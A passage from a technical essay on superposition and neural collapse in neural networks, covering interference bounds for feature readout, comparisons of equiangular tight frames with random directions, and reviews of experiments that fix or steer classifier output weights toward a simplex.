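With three active features, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one, so a threshold of 1/2 always separates them. With four, an inactive feature that overlaps positively with all of them has a readout of 4/7. An active feature that overlaps negatively with the other three also has a readout of 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. No threshold can separate these two cases, so thresholding is guaranteed to work only with three or fewer active features.

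The published example nevertheless recovers six active features, using a threshold of 6/7. An inactive feature's overlaps with the six active ones add up to at most 6/7, so it cannot exceed the threshold. An active feature exceeds it only if at least three of its overlaps with the other five are positive, which gives a reading of at least 8/7. All six active features in the example meet this condition, which makes them a favourable choice. If the signs were independent, with 21 in 49 positive, only about 2% of random groups of six would meet it.

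Recovery in this frame often fails even with four active features. A threshold of 4/7 excludes every inactive feature, but it also misses any active feature that overlaps negatively with all three others. About half of all groups of four contain such a feature, based on a count in the graph of positive overlaps.

Fifty features also fit in 25 dimensions as 25 perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors. This arrangement guarantees recovery of only one active feature, because opposite features cancel. But four features chosen at random include no opposite pair with probability 88%, and the readout is then perfect. At this size, the ETF guarantees recovery of more active features, while the opposite pairs recover random groups of four more often.

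Opposite pairs lose their advantage in higher dimensions. As in the birthday problem, the active features are likely to include an opposite pair once their number is of order √n. When n = 2d, this is of order √d, and tight frames with low coherence can usually allow many more active features to be recovered.

### Random sets of active features

For typical inputs, Ivanitskiy and colleagues let each feature be active independently with probability p, so that k = pn features are active on average. For unit vectors, their bias subtracts the average interference on each feature and places the threshold halfway between 0 and 1. The readout is then correct whenever

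|Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩(xⱼ − p)| < 1/2

for every i, where the sum runs over the other features j.

The terms of this sum are independent and average zero, so their variances add. The total variance is at most p times the sum of the squared overlaps of wᵢ with the whole set. In a tight frame of unit vectors that sum is n/d, so the variance is at most pn/d = k/d. Random interference therefore has a typical size of √(k/d). In the worst case, k overlaps of size about 1/√d all have the same sign and add up to k/√d, which is √k times the typical size.

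The readout has to be right for all n features at once. Bernstein's inequality, a bound on large deviations of such sums, shows that it succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

k ≤ d · (1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − c/6).

When the coherence c is well below 1/log n, the limit is of order d/log n, compared with √d in the worst case. This guarantee holds for every tight frame of unit vectors with low enough coherence, even if the overlaps are unequal. If the vectors also sum to zero, every feature has the same bias, −1/2 + k/n. Trained toy models also had negative biases that were about the same for all features.

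Recovering the value 1 as well as the set of active features is harder. If the doubled output must be within δ of the correct value everywhere, the first term in the bracket is multiplied by δ² and the second by δ. Requiring an error of at most 0.1 reduces the leading term a hundredfold.

The theorem's constants make it weak at moderate sizes. For the frame of 50 vectors, the bracket is negative at any success probability above one half, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For an ETF near Gerzon's limit and a success probability of 99%, the random guarantee exceeds the worst-case guarantee only above roughly 16,000 dimensions.

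Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the exact leading constants for random directions with Gaussian coordinates. When k of n features are active, chosen at random, reliable recovery needs about

d ≈ k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n−k)))²

dimensions. The formula has a simple explanation. Each reading is off by roughly a normal error of size √(k/d). Among the k active features, the largest downward error is about √(2 log k) times that size, and among the n − k inactive ones the largest upward error is about √(2 log(n−k)) times it. A threshold fits between the two groups if these two errors together are less than 1.

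Inactive features usually far outnumber active ones, so the best threshold is usually above 1/2, which makes false positives less likely. With the threshold fixed at 1/2, recovery needs about 8k log n dimensions, which matches the leading term of the theorem for tight frames. If log k is much smaller than log n, the best threshold reduces this to about 2k log n.

Li and colleagues also ask when threshold units can read out, for every pair of features, whether both are active. With the best common threshold, the readout requires about k(3√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n−k)))² dimensions. When k is small enough, this is again about 2k log n, although there are now about n²/2 outputs.

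### Readouts that differ from the encoding

So far the readout has used the same vectors as the encoding. Using different vectors would not reduce the interference below the Welch limit, which applies to every linear readout.

Let R be a readout matrix with one row per feature, each scaled so that its own feature, when active alone, gives a reading of 1. Without this condition, shrinking R would reduce the interference and the signal together. The matrix M = RW then has ones on its diagonal and the interference in its other entries. Its rank is at most d, because W maps the features into d dimensions.

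Let P be the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the columns of M. Then PM = M, and the squared entries of P add up to the rank of M. The trace of M is n, and it equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries of P and M. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

n² ≤ ‖P‖² ‖M‖² ≤ d‖M‖².

The same inequality gave the Welch bound when applied to the Gram matrix, so the average squared interference is again at least the square of that bound, (n−d)/(d(n−1)). One name for this limit is the biorthogonal Welch floor. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that frame theorists study the sum of squares in it as the cross frame potential.

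Equality holds only if M is a multiple of P, in which case M is the Gram matrix of a tight frame of unit vectors. A separate readout therefore cannot have less average interference than such a frame read out with its own vectors.

The limit rules out accurate linear readout when there are many features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call features ε-linearly represented if some linear readout gives every feature's value to within ε on every input. If the readout has no constant term, ε/(1−ε) must be at least the Welch bound, even when only one feature is active at a time. For n = d² this bound is 1/√(d+1), so the error cannot shrink faster than about 1/√d.

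The errors from active features accumulate. If each of the n features is active independently with probability p = k/n, so that k are active on average, the variance of the error, averaged over all readings, is at least p(1−p)(n/d − 1). Adding a constant to a reading doesn't change this variance. At n = d², the lower bound is about k/d.

For a million features in 1,000 dimensions with ten active, each reading has a root-mean-square error of about 0.1. The squared errors over all million readings add up to about 10,000, while the squares of the correct values add up to only 10. A threshold can remove nearly all of this error. By the formula of Li and colleagues, identifying ten active features among a million takes about 550 dimensions, so with random feature directions, 1,000 dimensions are ample for most inputs. The Welch limit applies to the linear readings, but a threshold can still turn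 them into an exact list of the active features.

This distinction matters for computation over several layers, because errors in one layer feed into the next unless they are corrected. Hänni and colleagues use the stricter ε-linear definition because it lets a further layer compute logical combinations of the features. If a linear boundary only separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the gap between the two groups may be too small for that. For deep networks, they add layers that correct errors, which allows a network of width d to emulate certain sparse circuits of width d^1.5, up to logarithmic factors.

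Even with thresholds, the number of usable features is limited. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. The number of features a layer can compute in these problems therefore grows more slowly than the square of its width.

The √d limit for ETFs applies to the one-step readout, and a slower decoder may do better with the same activations, as it did for the colour triangle. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* contrasts a fixed encoder with sparse coding methods, which search for the active features separately for each input. These methods can have guarantees from compressed sensing that the fixed encoder lacks.

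### ETFs and random directions compared

For a matrix W with independent Gaussian entries and n ≥ d ≥ 100, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%,

½√(d/log(40n²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2)√(5d),

with the lower limit rounded down and the upper one rounded up. The limit on active features is again between k′/2 and k′. Since only the lower bound contains a logarithm, the theorem doesn't settle whether random directions are worse than an ETF.

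Random directions are worse than an ETF when n is large. After rescaling to length one, the overlaps of one random vector with the others are nearly normal, with a typical size of 1/√d. The k largest are therefore around √(2 log(n/k)/d), and the worst input activates those k features. In an ETF, no overlap is larger than the typical one. Random directions therefore allow fewer active features in the worst case, by a factor of about √(2 log n) if k is much smaller than n.

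For 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions, this factor is about 4.7. An ETF of that size would allow recovery of up to 14 active features, but no such ETF exists. Random directions allow recovery of about three by this estimate.

The gain over random directions is much smaller on typical inputs. The average squared overlap of random directions is (n−1)/(n−d) times that of a tight frame, so a tight frame can have that many times as many active features for the same interference variance. This factor is about 2 when n = 2d, but only 1.016 for 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions. Every tight frame has this smaller variance, whether or not its overlaps are equal.

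At this size, the formula of Li and colleagues implies that about 15 active features can be recovered from random directions on typical inputs. No ETF of this size exists, but one would guarantee recovery of roughly the same number on every input.

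## Whether neural collapse is a case of superposition

In a classifier, exactly one class is correct at a time, so exactly one feature is active. Neural collapse might therefore be superposition with one active feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention "certain qualitative similarities" but regard the two phenomena as distinct, without giving detailed reasons. Their opinion carries some weight because one of them, Dustin Mixon, also helped to introduce the unconstrained features model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). Published arguments for the opposite view are hard to find, but one can argue for it on the grounds that both settings can produce the same matrix and pose the same problem.

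### The same matrix

With n features and n − 1 dimensions, W must map some direction u in the space of inputs to zero. If W preserves lengths and angles otherwise, and u has length one, then

WᵀW = I − uuᵀ.

For u = (1, …, 1)/√n, the matrix I − uuᵀ is I − J/n, where J is the matrix of ones. Up to scale, it is the Gram matrix of a regular simplex. Elhage and colleagues describe this case as, in some sense, the "minimal possible superposition". They argue that the all-ones direction is the best one to lose when features are equally important and sparse.

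The optimal output weights of a classifier have the same Gram matrix up to scale. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) states this for the case with as many dimensions as classes. The first premise is therefore correct, but the toy model and the classifier differ in this case. With n dimensions, W doesn't have to lose any direction, so a toy model with n features can make them perpendicular and reconstruct every input exactly, whereas the classifier's best arrangement is still the simplex.

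Closeness to the identity doesn't single out the simplex either. The squared entries of the error uuᵀ add up to 1 for every u, so in a linear model with independent features of equal variance, all choices of u give the same loss. The all-ones direction minimizes the largest error in any single entry, making it 1/n. Whether that matters depends on what happens after the matrix multiplication. By the earlier calculation for unit vectors and rare features, the toy model does slightly better by losing the direction (1, 1, 0, …, 0), which turns two features into an opposite pair, whereas in the classifier, softmax makes the simplex the best choice.

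### The two objectives side by side

To compare the problems, write the label of class c as a vector x with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the activations have already collapsed, and let the columns of H be the n activations that remain. The activation for a label x is then Hx, and the objectives are to minimise the average of:

- toy model: ‖x − ReLU(WᵀWx + b)‖²
- classifier with squared loss: ‖x − (WᵀHx + b)‖²
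- classifier with cross-entropy: −log p_c, where p = softmax(WᵀHx + b)

In this form, the classifier with squared loss also compresses a vector of n numbers to d numbers and reconstructs it. If H equals W, both models compute WᵀWx + b. The remaining differences are:

| | Toy model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Active at once | none, one or several features | exactly one class |
| Strength | varies between 0 and 1 | always 1 |
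| Encoder and readout | W and its transpose | H and Wᵀ, learned separately |
| Final step | ReLU | softmax, or none with squared loss |
| Activations for the same x | one | one per training example, before collapse |

Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a simplex brings the classifier's squared loss to zero if each activation is the right positive multiple of its class's output weights and all biases have the right positive value. For the colour triangle, red alone gives the inner products (1, −1/2, −1/2). Multiplying them by 2/3 and adding 1/3 gives (1, 0, 0) without a ReLU.

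The entries of each label add up to 1, so the n labels vary in only n − 1 directions. A simplex in n − 1 dimensions therefore keeps all the information that distinguishes them. It loses only the sum of the entries, which is the same for every label, and the bias adds it back.

In the toy model, the sum of the feature activations varies from input to input, and losing it can make different inputs indistinguishable. For example, the colour triangle maps three equally active features to the same point as an empty input, though neither input occurs in classification.

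Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, show that for squared loss and classes of equal size, the uncentred class means change from a simplex to perpendicular vectors as the penalty on the bias increases. They also show that the bias centres the label vectors, whatever those vectors are.

Suppose there are n classes with one example each, W and H have weight decay λ, the bias has weight decay λ_b, and all three penalties are weak enough for the network to fit the labels almost exactly. The best bias for every class is then the smaller of λ/λ_b and 1/n. With bias β, the cosine between two class means is −β/(1 − β). For three classes, the cosine stays at −1/2 until λ_b reaches 3λ, is −0.2 at 6λ, and approaches zero as λ_b grows further.

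### Giving labels to the toy model

The second premise is that the two problems coincide when one feature is active. One can test this by giving the toy model class labels as inputs, so that exactly one feature is active, always at strength 1. The reconstruction is exact if, for every i and every j ≠ i,

‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ = 1 and ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bᵢ ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives ‖wᵢ‖² − ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ ≥ 1. Adding this up over all n(n−1) ordered pairs gives

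n · Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖w₁ + … + wₙ‖² ≥ n(n−1),

so the squared lengths must add up to at least n − 1. Only a regular simplex reaches this minimum. Its vectors have squared length (n−1)/n, and every bias is 1/n. Perpendicular vectors need a total of n. With class labels as inputs and a very weak weight decay, the toy model's optimum is therefore the simplex of neural collapse, even if there are hundreds of spare dimensions.

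The simplex loses this advantage as soon as some inputs have no active feature. A positive bias would then produce a false reading on all n features, so exact reconstruction requires every bias to be zero or negative and every vector to have length at least one. Perpendicular unit vectors and the simplex tie. Varying strengths have the same effect, because a reading can be proportional to the strength only if the bias is zero. If every pair of features is also sometimes active together, any overlap causes errors:

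| Active features, each at strength 1 | Smallest vectors that give exact reconstruction, for n ≤ d |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | Regular simplex |
| None or one | Any unit vectors without positive overlaps |
| None, one or two | Perpendicular unit vectors |

The second premise therefore holds only in a narrower limit than "one active feature" suggests, and making independent features sparser doesn't approach that limit. If each of the three colours is active in 5% of inputs, about 86% of inputs contain no colour at all, and this share approaches 100% as the colours become rarer. Elhage and colleagues' sets of mutually exclusive features come closer, since at most one member of a set is active at a time. But sometimes no member is active, and the active member's strength varies. A classifier's labels correspond to a single set in which one member is always active at full strength.

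Features in superposition may exclude one another, which weakens the objection that neural collapse isn't superposition because its classes are mutually exclusive. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which rarely occur in the same text, so a model can reuse the same dimensions for both. The stronger objection is that a classifier's labels don't include "none of these".

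### Ten classes in 512 dimensions

CIFAR10 has ten classes and a typical last layer has 512 dimensions, so the simplex the classes form isn't superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense, which requires more features than dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same criterion.

A definition based on overlap alone would count the ten class means as superposition, because their cosines are −1/9 after centring. Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlap and recovery, but in their setting the features outnumber the dimensions. They also propose measuring the benefit of superposition by comparing the reconstruction with the best one that uses perpendicular directions at the same width. For ten classes in 512 dimensions, the benefit is zero because perpendicular directions already allow exact reconstruction.

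The benefit is zero even in nine dimensions if the readout may include a bias. If nine classes have perpendicular directions and the tenth has the zero vector, a linear readout with a bias recovers all ten, because the tenth entry of the label is 1 minus the sum of the other nine. The simplex achieves the same reconstruction with smaller weights or, under cross-entropy, a lower loss for the same vector length, but it adds no capacity for an extra class here.

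Some definitions of neural collapse don't require overlap. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) allows the class means to form either an equiangular tight frame or a set of perpendicular vectors. Perpendicular class means become a simplex after centring, but the toy model has no corresponding step. Its origin represents the empty input, so moving it would change what the vectors represent.

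Training confines the class means to few of the available dimensions, so one could reply that it creates its own shortage of room. This reply is weak for the simplex, which loses only a direction that carries no information about the class. It is stronger for the low-rank construction of Súkeník and colleagues, which fits ten class means into five dimensions and needs a ReLU to separate them again. That construction resembles superposition more than the simplex does, but it differs from full neural collapse.

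### Variation within classes and learned alignment

Neural collapse also removes the variation within each class. This has no counterpart in the toy model, where the feature strengths determine the activation exactly. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* calls this the most basic property of neural collapse. It proves that, in a network with a trained two-layer part below the output layer, the variation within classes is small at points where the training loss and its gradient are both small. The result does not depend on the angles between class means.

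Pretrained models usually retain much of this variation, and some of it resembles superposition. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) found that the examples of a class vary along the means of a few rival classes. In the language model Qwen3-32B, for example, activations for "cookie" vary along the means for "food" and "delicious".

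To test whether this causes errors, Avidan and colleagues rotated the examples of each class at random around their class mean. This preserves the class means and the amount of variation but destroys the variation's alignment with the rivals. They applied the rotation to activations of the image model DINOv3 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and classified each image by its inner products with the class means rescaled to length one. The rotation raised accuracy from 85.5% to 100%.

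Avidan and colleagues explain each example's classification with a few class directions, and compare this description to the sparse features that interpretability researchers look for. On this reading, an activation contains the direction of its own class and smaller amounts of a few others, much like a toy model's activation with several active features. Full collapse would leave only the direction of its own class. In this respect, activations resemble superposition less as collapse proceeds.

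The encoder and readout are aligned by design in the toy model, while the classifier learns this alignment. The alignment matters less, because superposition doesn't require tied matrices. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis of a toy model with separate matrices, in which the product of readout and encoder still had equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries that averaged zero.

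### More classes than dimensions

The objection about spare room does not apply when there are more than d + 1 classes, because the classes then outnumber the dimensions. Up to 2d classes are best arranged as simplices in perpendicular subspaces, and toy models also produce figures of this kind. Alcala and colleagues call this neural collapse with different geometric figures. If classes count as features, it is also superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense.

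Liu and colleagues do count them this way when they treat a language model's tokens as features, because the tokens far outnumber the dimensions. Their published position is the closest to treating the two phenomena as one, but it applies only where dimensions are scarce, so it doesn't extend to ten classes in 512 dimensions.

The two problems are also mathematically closer if we suppose again that the toy model receives labels, and that all its vectors have the same length. If the largest signed overlap between their directions is α, exact reconstruction requires a squared length of at least 1/(1 − α). The vectors can therefore be shortest when their directions minimise α, and finding such directions is the Tammes problem. If Jiang and colleagues are right that softmax codes also solve this problem, the toy model with labels as inputs has the same best arrangements as normalised classifiers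 at low temperature, for any number of classes.

With ordinary toy-model inputs, the two problems agree only partly. For n = 2d, perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors are the only arrangement without positive overlaps, so both problems lead to it when positive overlaps matter most. For five vectors in a plane, normalised classifiers at low temperature and the toy models trained at 5% density both form a regular pentagon. For n between d + 2 and 2d − 1, several arrangements avoid positive overlaps, and the losses rank them differently, as the example of six vectors in four dimensions showed. Cross-entropy depends on the scores of the wrong classes when one class is present, whereas the toy model's loss depends on the errors that two features cause when both are active.

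Sums of simplices thus remove the objection about the number of dimensions, but not the one about which features occur together. Next-token prediction weakens that second objection, because a context with several possible continuations needs an activation that carries information about several tokens at once, just as a toy model's activation carries information about several features. It is therefore reasonable to describe a language model's output weights as features in superposition. For an image classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions, "superposition" would mean little more than that the centred class means are not perpendicular.

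## Whether the shared geometry is optimal

A simplex could be the best arrangement of vectors in four senses. It could have the lowest coherence, give the lowest training loss, lead to the best performance on new data, or be the most useful for other tasks and for interpreting the network.

Neither classifiers nor toy models minimise coherence. Ten classes in 512 dimensions could have coherence 0, but training gives them the simplex's 1/9. The toy models' orthogonal sums of simplices have coherences far above the Welch bound. But the simplex provably gives the lowest training loss in the unconstrained features model, if the classes are equally large and the feature space has enough dimensions. Several groups have run experiments with the simplex built into real networks to test whether it helps them too.

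### Fixing the output weights in advance

If the output weights end up as a simplex, one can fix them as a simplex from the start and train only the other layers. Zhu and colleagues did this with a ResNet18 on MNIST and both a ResNet18 and a ResNet50 on CIFAR10. Accuracy and within-class variation were about the same as with learned output weights.

They also reported a memory saving of 20.7% on ResNet18, which came from narrowing the last layer from 512 dimensions to ten, with all weights still trained. The same change saved 4.45% on ResNet50, and neither network lost accuracy. Fixing the output weights of the original ResNet18 would save little, because with ten classes and 512 dimensions they are only 5,120 of its roughly 11 million parameters. It saves more when there are many classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would remove 8% of the trained parameters of a ResNet50 and 53%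 of those of ShuffleNet, a much smaller network.

These experiments show that a fixed simplex does no harm, but they do not show that it works better than fixed perpendicular output weights. Under cross-entropy the two are almost the same classifier. Centring perpendicular vectors gives a simplex, and the resulting shift in the scores leaves the softmax output unchanged. The remaining difference is that the centred vectors are shorter, by about 5% for ten classes. Elad Hoffer, Itay Hubara and Daniel Soudry had already trained networks with fixed perpendicular output weights in 2018.

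In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried fixing the output weights as a simplex when classes differ in size. Learned output weights for rare classes can merge in this setting (minority collapse), and fixing the weights prevents this. In the model with free activations of limited length, each example's loss then depends only on its own activation, so class sizes no longer affect which activation is best.

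Yang and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with a squared loss, which for unit vectors is ½(⟨w_c, h⟩ − 1)². It pulls an activation towards its own class's vector and ignores the other classes, whose vectors are already far apart. On a version of CIFAR10 whose largest class had 200 times as many examples as its smallest, a ResNet's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.9%. Over four datasets and several degrees of imbalance, the average gain was 2.0 percentage points for ResNets and 1.1 for DenseNets, though accuracy fell slightly in a few cases. On an imbalanced version of ImageNet, the gain depended on how long training lasted:

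| Passes through the data | Learned weights, cross-entropy | Fixed simplex, squared loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34.6% | 41.8% | 7.2 |
| 120 | 41.9% | 43.2% | 1.3 |
| 150 | 42.5% | 43.8% | 1.3 |
| 180 | 44.3% | 44.7% | 0.4 |

Most of the advantage on this dataset is therefore speed. The gains are also hard to attribute to equal angles, because Yang and colleagues also changed the loss and set the length of each output weight vector according to class size. With ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR10, the fixed simplex helped at moderate imbalance but not at the most extreme. It also worked badly with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images.

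### Steering towards the nearest simplex

A fixed simplex has an arbitrary orientation, which the earlier layers must learn to match. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, instead reset the output weights at every training step to the simplex nearest the current class means. Let H̃ contain the centred class means and M̃ a reference simplex, both scaled so that their squared entries add up to 1. The method looks for a matrix U with perpendicular unit columns that minimises

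‖H̃ − UM̃‖²,

plus a small penalty for moving away from the previous U. The columns of UM̃, rescaled, become the output weights. To steady the result, H̃ is a running average over many batches.

Markou and colleagues compared this method with learned output weights and with a fixed simplex, normalising the activations and output weights in all three. They trained every combination with five random seeds for 200 passes through the data. The median test accuracies at the end were:

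| Dataset and network | Learned weights | Fixed simplex | Nearest simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR10, VGG13 | 90.3% | 72.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet50 | 51.3% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR100, VGG13 | 67.5% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| STL10, ResNet50 | 63.6% | 64.3% | 62.8% |
| STL10, VGG13 | 81.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.4% |

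After 50 passes the nearest simplex had the highest median in six of the seven rows, but after 200 passes it led in only three. Even the large gap on ImageNet may only mean that the nearest simplex trains faster. Markou and colleagues point out that in earlier published results with the same optimiser, learned weights reached 65.5% after 350 passes.

The fixed simplex did worse than learned weights on CIFAR100, and its results for VGG13 on CIFAR10 ranged from 57% to 91%. In at least one of those runs, the network did not fit its training data. If the activations can be chosen freely, every orientation of the simplex has the same minimum loss, so the problem must be that the earlier layers have difficulty reaching the fixed one.

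A more recent test, *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses radar images. The network first learns some classes of target, then more in seven further sessions, with only a few examples of each new class. A fixed simplex suits this task because it reserves a direction for each future class, so the vectors of earlier classes need not move. Zhang and colleagues' method had the highest final accuracy of those compared. NC-FSCIL, one of the other methods, also uses a fixed simplex, so the lead over it must come from something else, such as the directions that Zhang and colleagues transfer from ordinary photographs. They also cite the view that strict convergence to a simplex is "overly idealized" when data are scarce, and use perpendicular subspaces as an intermediate target.

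### Equally collapsed networks can generalise differently

Neural collapse describes a network's activations on the training examples, and many different networks can produce the same collapsed activations. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with three algorithms, and all of them collapsed, but their test accuracies differed noticeably. In the extreme case, large networks collapse even when the training labels are assigned at random, although with ten classes such a network can do no better than 10% on new examples.

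Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy keep improving after training accuracy had reached its maximum. In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain this with an upper bound on the test error. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the rest of the bound shrinks as the gap between the scores of two classes grows. Further training widens these gaps, so the bound falls.

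The same random labels are a reason to doubt this explanation. The main term in the limit on the error rate is R/γ, where R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the networks under consideration can match random labels. If they can fit random labels with gap γ, then R is at least about γ and the term is at least about 1, which makes the limit trivial because an error rate can't exceed 1. The argument may be right about the direction of the effect, but it can't show that a large network will generalise.

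Another way to test the importance of separation is to compare networks whose class vectors are equally far apart. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, using what they call Grassmannian frames. A Grassmannian frame is normally a set of unit vectors with the lowest possible coherence, but they minimise the largest signed overlap. For four classes in a plane, this gives the cross, which has coherence 1.

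They used six dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR10 and 64 for the 100 classes of CIFAR100. For each network they made ten copies of one frame, either by reassigning the class labels to its vectors or by rotating it, and trained with each copy as fixed output weights. The random seed was always the same. Training accuracy was at or very near 100% every time, and the training losses were practically identical. The gap between the best and worst test accuracy, in percentage points, was:

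| Dataset | Network | Labels reassigned | Frame rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | VGG11 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet34 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR100 | VGG11 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet34 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR100 | DenseNet121 | 0.84 | 1.59 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the order and direction of the class vectors affect generalisation. They plausibly explain the effect of order by noting that cats and dogs look alike, so their vectors should be neighbours. They don't explain the effect of rotating the vectors, which surprised them.

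Ordinary variation between training runs could explain the rotation results. These networks have an added linear layer A that reduces the activations to six or 64 dimensions. If x is the input to that layer and R a rotation, then

⟨Rw, Ax⟩ = ⟨w, RᵀAx⟩.

Rotating the output weights is therefore equivalent to rotating the starting values of A instead, and the two remain equivalent throughout gradient descent. Since A starts with random values, a rotation is nearly the same as a new random seed for that layer. Reassigning the labels gave a smaller gap than rotation in five of the six rows, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the order of the labels matters either.

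The order of the classes could make little difference here, because in the best arrangements of ten classes in six dimensions about four fifths of the pairs are perpendicular however the labels are assigned. Jiang and colleagues' experiments in two dimensions, where separating similar classes clearly lowered accuracy, are better evidence of whether order matters.

In the paper on generalisation, Gao and colleagues repeated the test with true simplices and again found that test accuracy varied. Similarity between classes cannot be the reason, because every reordering of the corners of a regular simplex is a rotation or reflection, so no assignment of labels puts cats closer to dogs than to trucks. Gao and colleagues reply that real networks never collapse exactly, so the gaps between classes differ from pair to pair. But those differences arise during training and are not part of the simplex.

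### New examples and new tasks

Wide separation is clearly best in one simple model of new data, where examples scatter around their class mean equally in all directions. If the scatter is small, most errors occur between the two closest classes, so the best arrangement makes the smallest distance between class means as large as possible. Real activations don't scatter equally, however. Avidan and colleagues' rotation experiment showed that the variation within a class points towards rival classes.

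Like the random-label experiments, this shows why collapse on training data should be distinguished from collapse on new data. *Limitations of neural collapse for understanding generalization in deep learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) makes this distinction and reports that networks often collapse on the training set but not on the test set. It also gives examples in which longer training made the last-layer activations worse for a different task.

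Tomer Galanti, András György and Marcus Hutter reached a more favourable conclusion in the same year. In their theoretical framework, neural collapse helps a network generalise to new examples and new classes. Both results can be right, because the effect depends on the new task. If the new classes are about as distinct as the old ones, a network that forms tight clusters should separate them well from a few examples. But if the new task divides an old class into parts, it depends on the variation within that class. A fully collapsed network trained to recognise dogs as a single class gives a poodle and a beagle the same last-layer activation, so no readout from that layer can tell them apart, although earlier layers may still contain the difference.

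Zhu and colleagues mention a rival view, that each class should have its own subspace with as many dimensions as possible rather than collapse to a point, so that the activations keep the differences between examples. Researchers who take this approach report that it makes networks more robust to wrong labels in the training data.

### Equal angles and interchangeable classes

The simplex is optimal for the training loss because the unconstrained features model is symmetric across classes. With one activation per class, the scores form an n-by-n table Z = WᵀH, and cross-entropy is a function of Z. If W and H have the same weight decay, the smallest penalty among all W and H that produce a given Z is proportional to the sum of Z's singular values. Both the cross-entropy and this penalty are convex in Z, and renumbering the classes changes neither.

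Averaging Z over all n! ways of numbering the classes gives a table whose total loss, by convexity, is no higher than that of Z. The diagonal entries of this table are all equal, and so are the off-diagonal entries. Removing the constant that softmax ignores leaves a multiple of I − J/n, the table of a simplex.

The argument also needs at least n − 1 dimensions, because the averaged table generally has rank n − 1. With fewer dimensions, the average of two possible tables may not be possible, and the best arrangements then have unequal angles even for interchangeable classes. Even with enough dimensions, the angles become unequal if the classes are not interchangeable.

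Suppose the labels are probabilities, because people disagree about blurred photographs. A picture of a cat gets 0.80 for cat, 0.16 for dog and 0.04 for truck, and a picture of a dog gets the same with cat and dog exchanged. A picture of a truck gets 0.976 for truck and 0.012 for each animal. An exact calculation gives the smallest output weights and activations that reproduce these probabilities. The vectors for cat and dog are about 93 degrees apart, and each is about 134 degrees from the vector for truck, which is 38% longer than either. Vectors from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners, 120 degrees apart, would give the wrong probabilities whatever the triangle's size.

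Image datasets usually give each picture a single label, which hides this structure. The structure is visible in next-token prediction because the same context can have several continuations with different frequencies. Features in toy models also lose their regular arrangement when they differ in frequency or tend to occur together.

### Days on a circle

Similarity alone doesn't capture some relations between features. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days have cosine 0.62, days two apart −0.22 and days three apart −0.90. Moving one day forward is then always the same rotation, a seventh of a turn, whether from Monday to Tuesday or from Sunday to Monday.

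A simplex would give every pair of days the cosine −1/6. It would need six dimensions instead of two, and Monday would be as far from Tuesday as from Thursday. Projecting the simplex onto a suitable plane would still give seven evenly spaced days in the right order, but other planes would give any of the other 359 circular orders equally well (ignoring direction and starting point). A readout could still use the right order, but it would have to learn it separately, because the distances between the vectors would no longer encode it.

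The simplex does have an advantage under noise. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart on a unit circle and 1.53 apart in the simplex, so noise is more likely to cause Monday to be mistaken for Tuesday on the circle. However, errors on the circle tend to give a neighbouring day, whereas in the simplex every wrong day is equally likely if the noise has no preferred direction. Which code is better depends on whether confusing neighbouring days is less harmful than other errors.

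Ivanov and colleagues use the days of the week to distinguish two reasons why features overlap. In *incidental* interference, unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In *structural* interference, features share a subspace because the model uses the relations between them. Their other examples of structural interference are helices in models that do modular arithmetic and a curved surface on which the DNA model Evo 2 arranges species by ancestry. Equal angles would be a reasonable target for incidental interference, but would remove the information in structural interference.

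### Overlaps in a recovered dictionary

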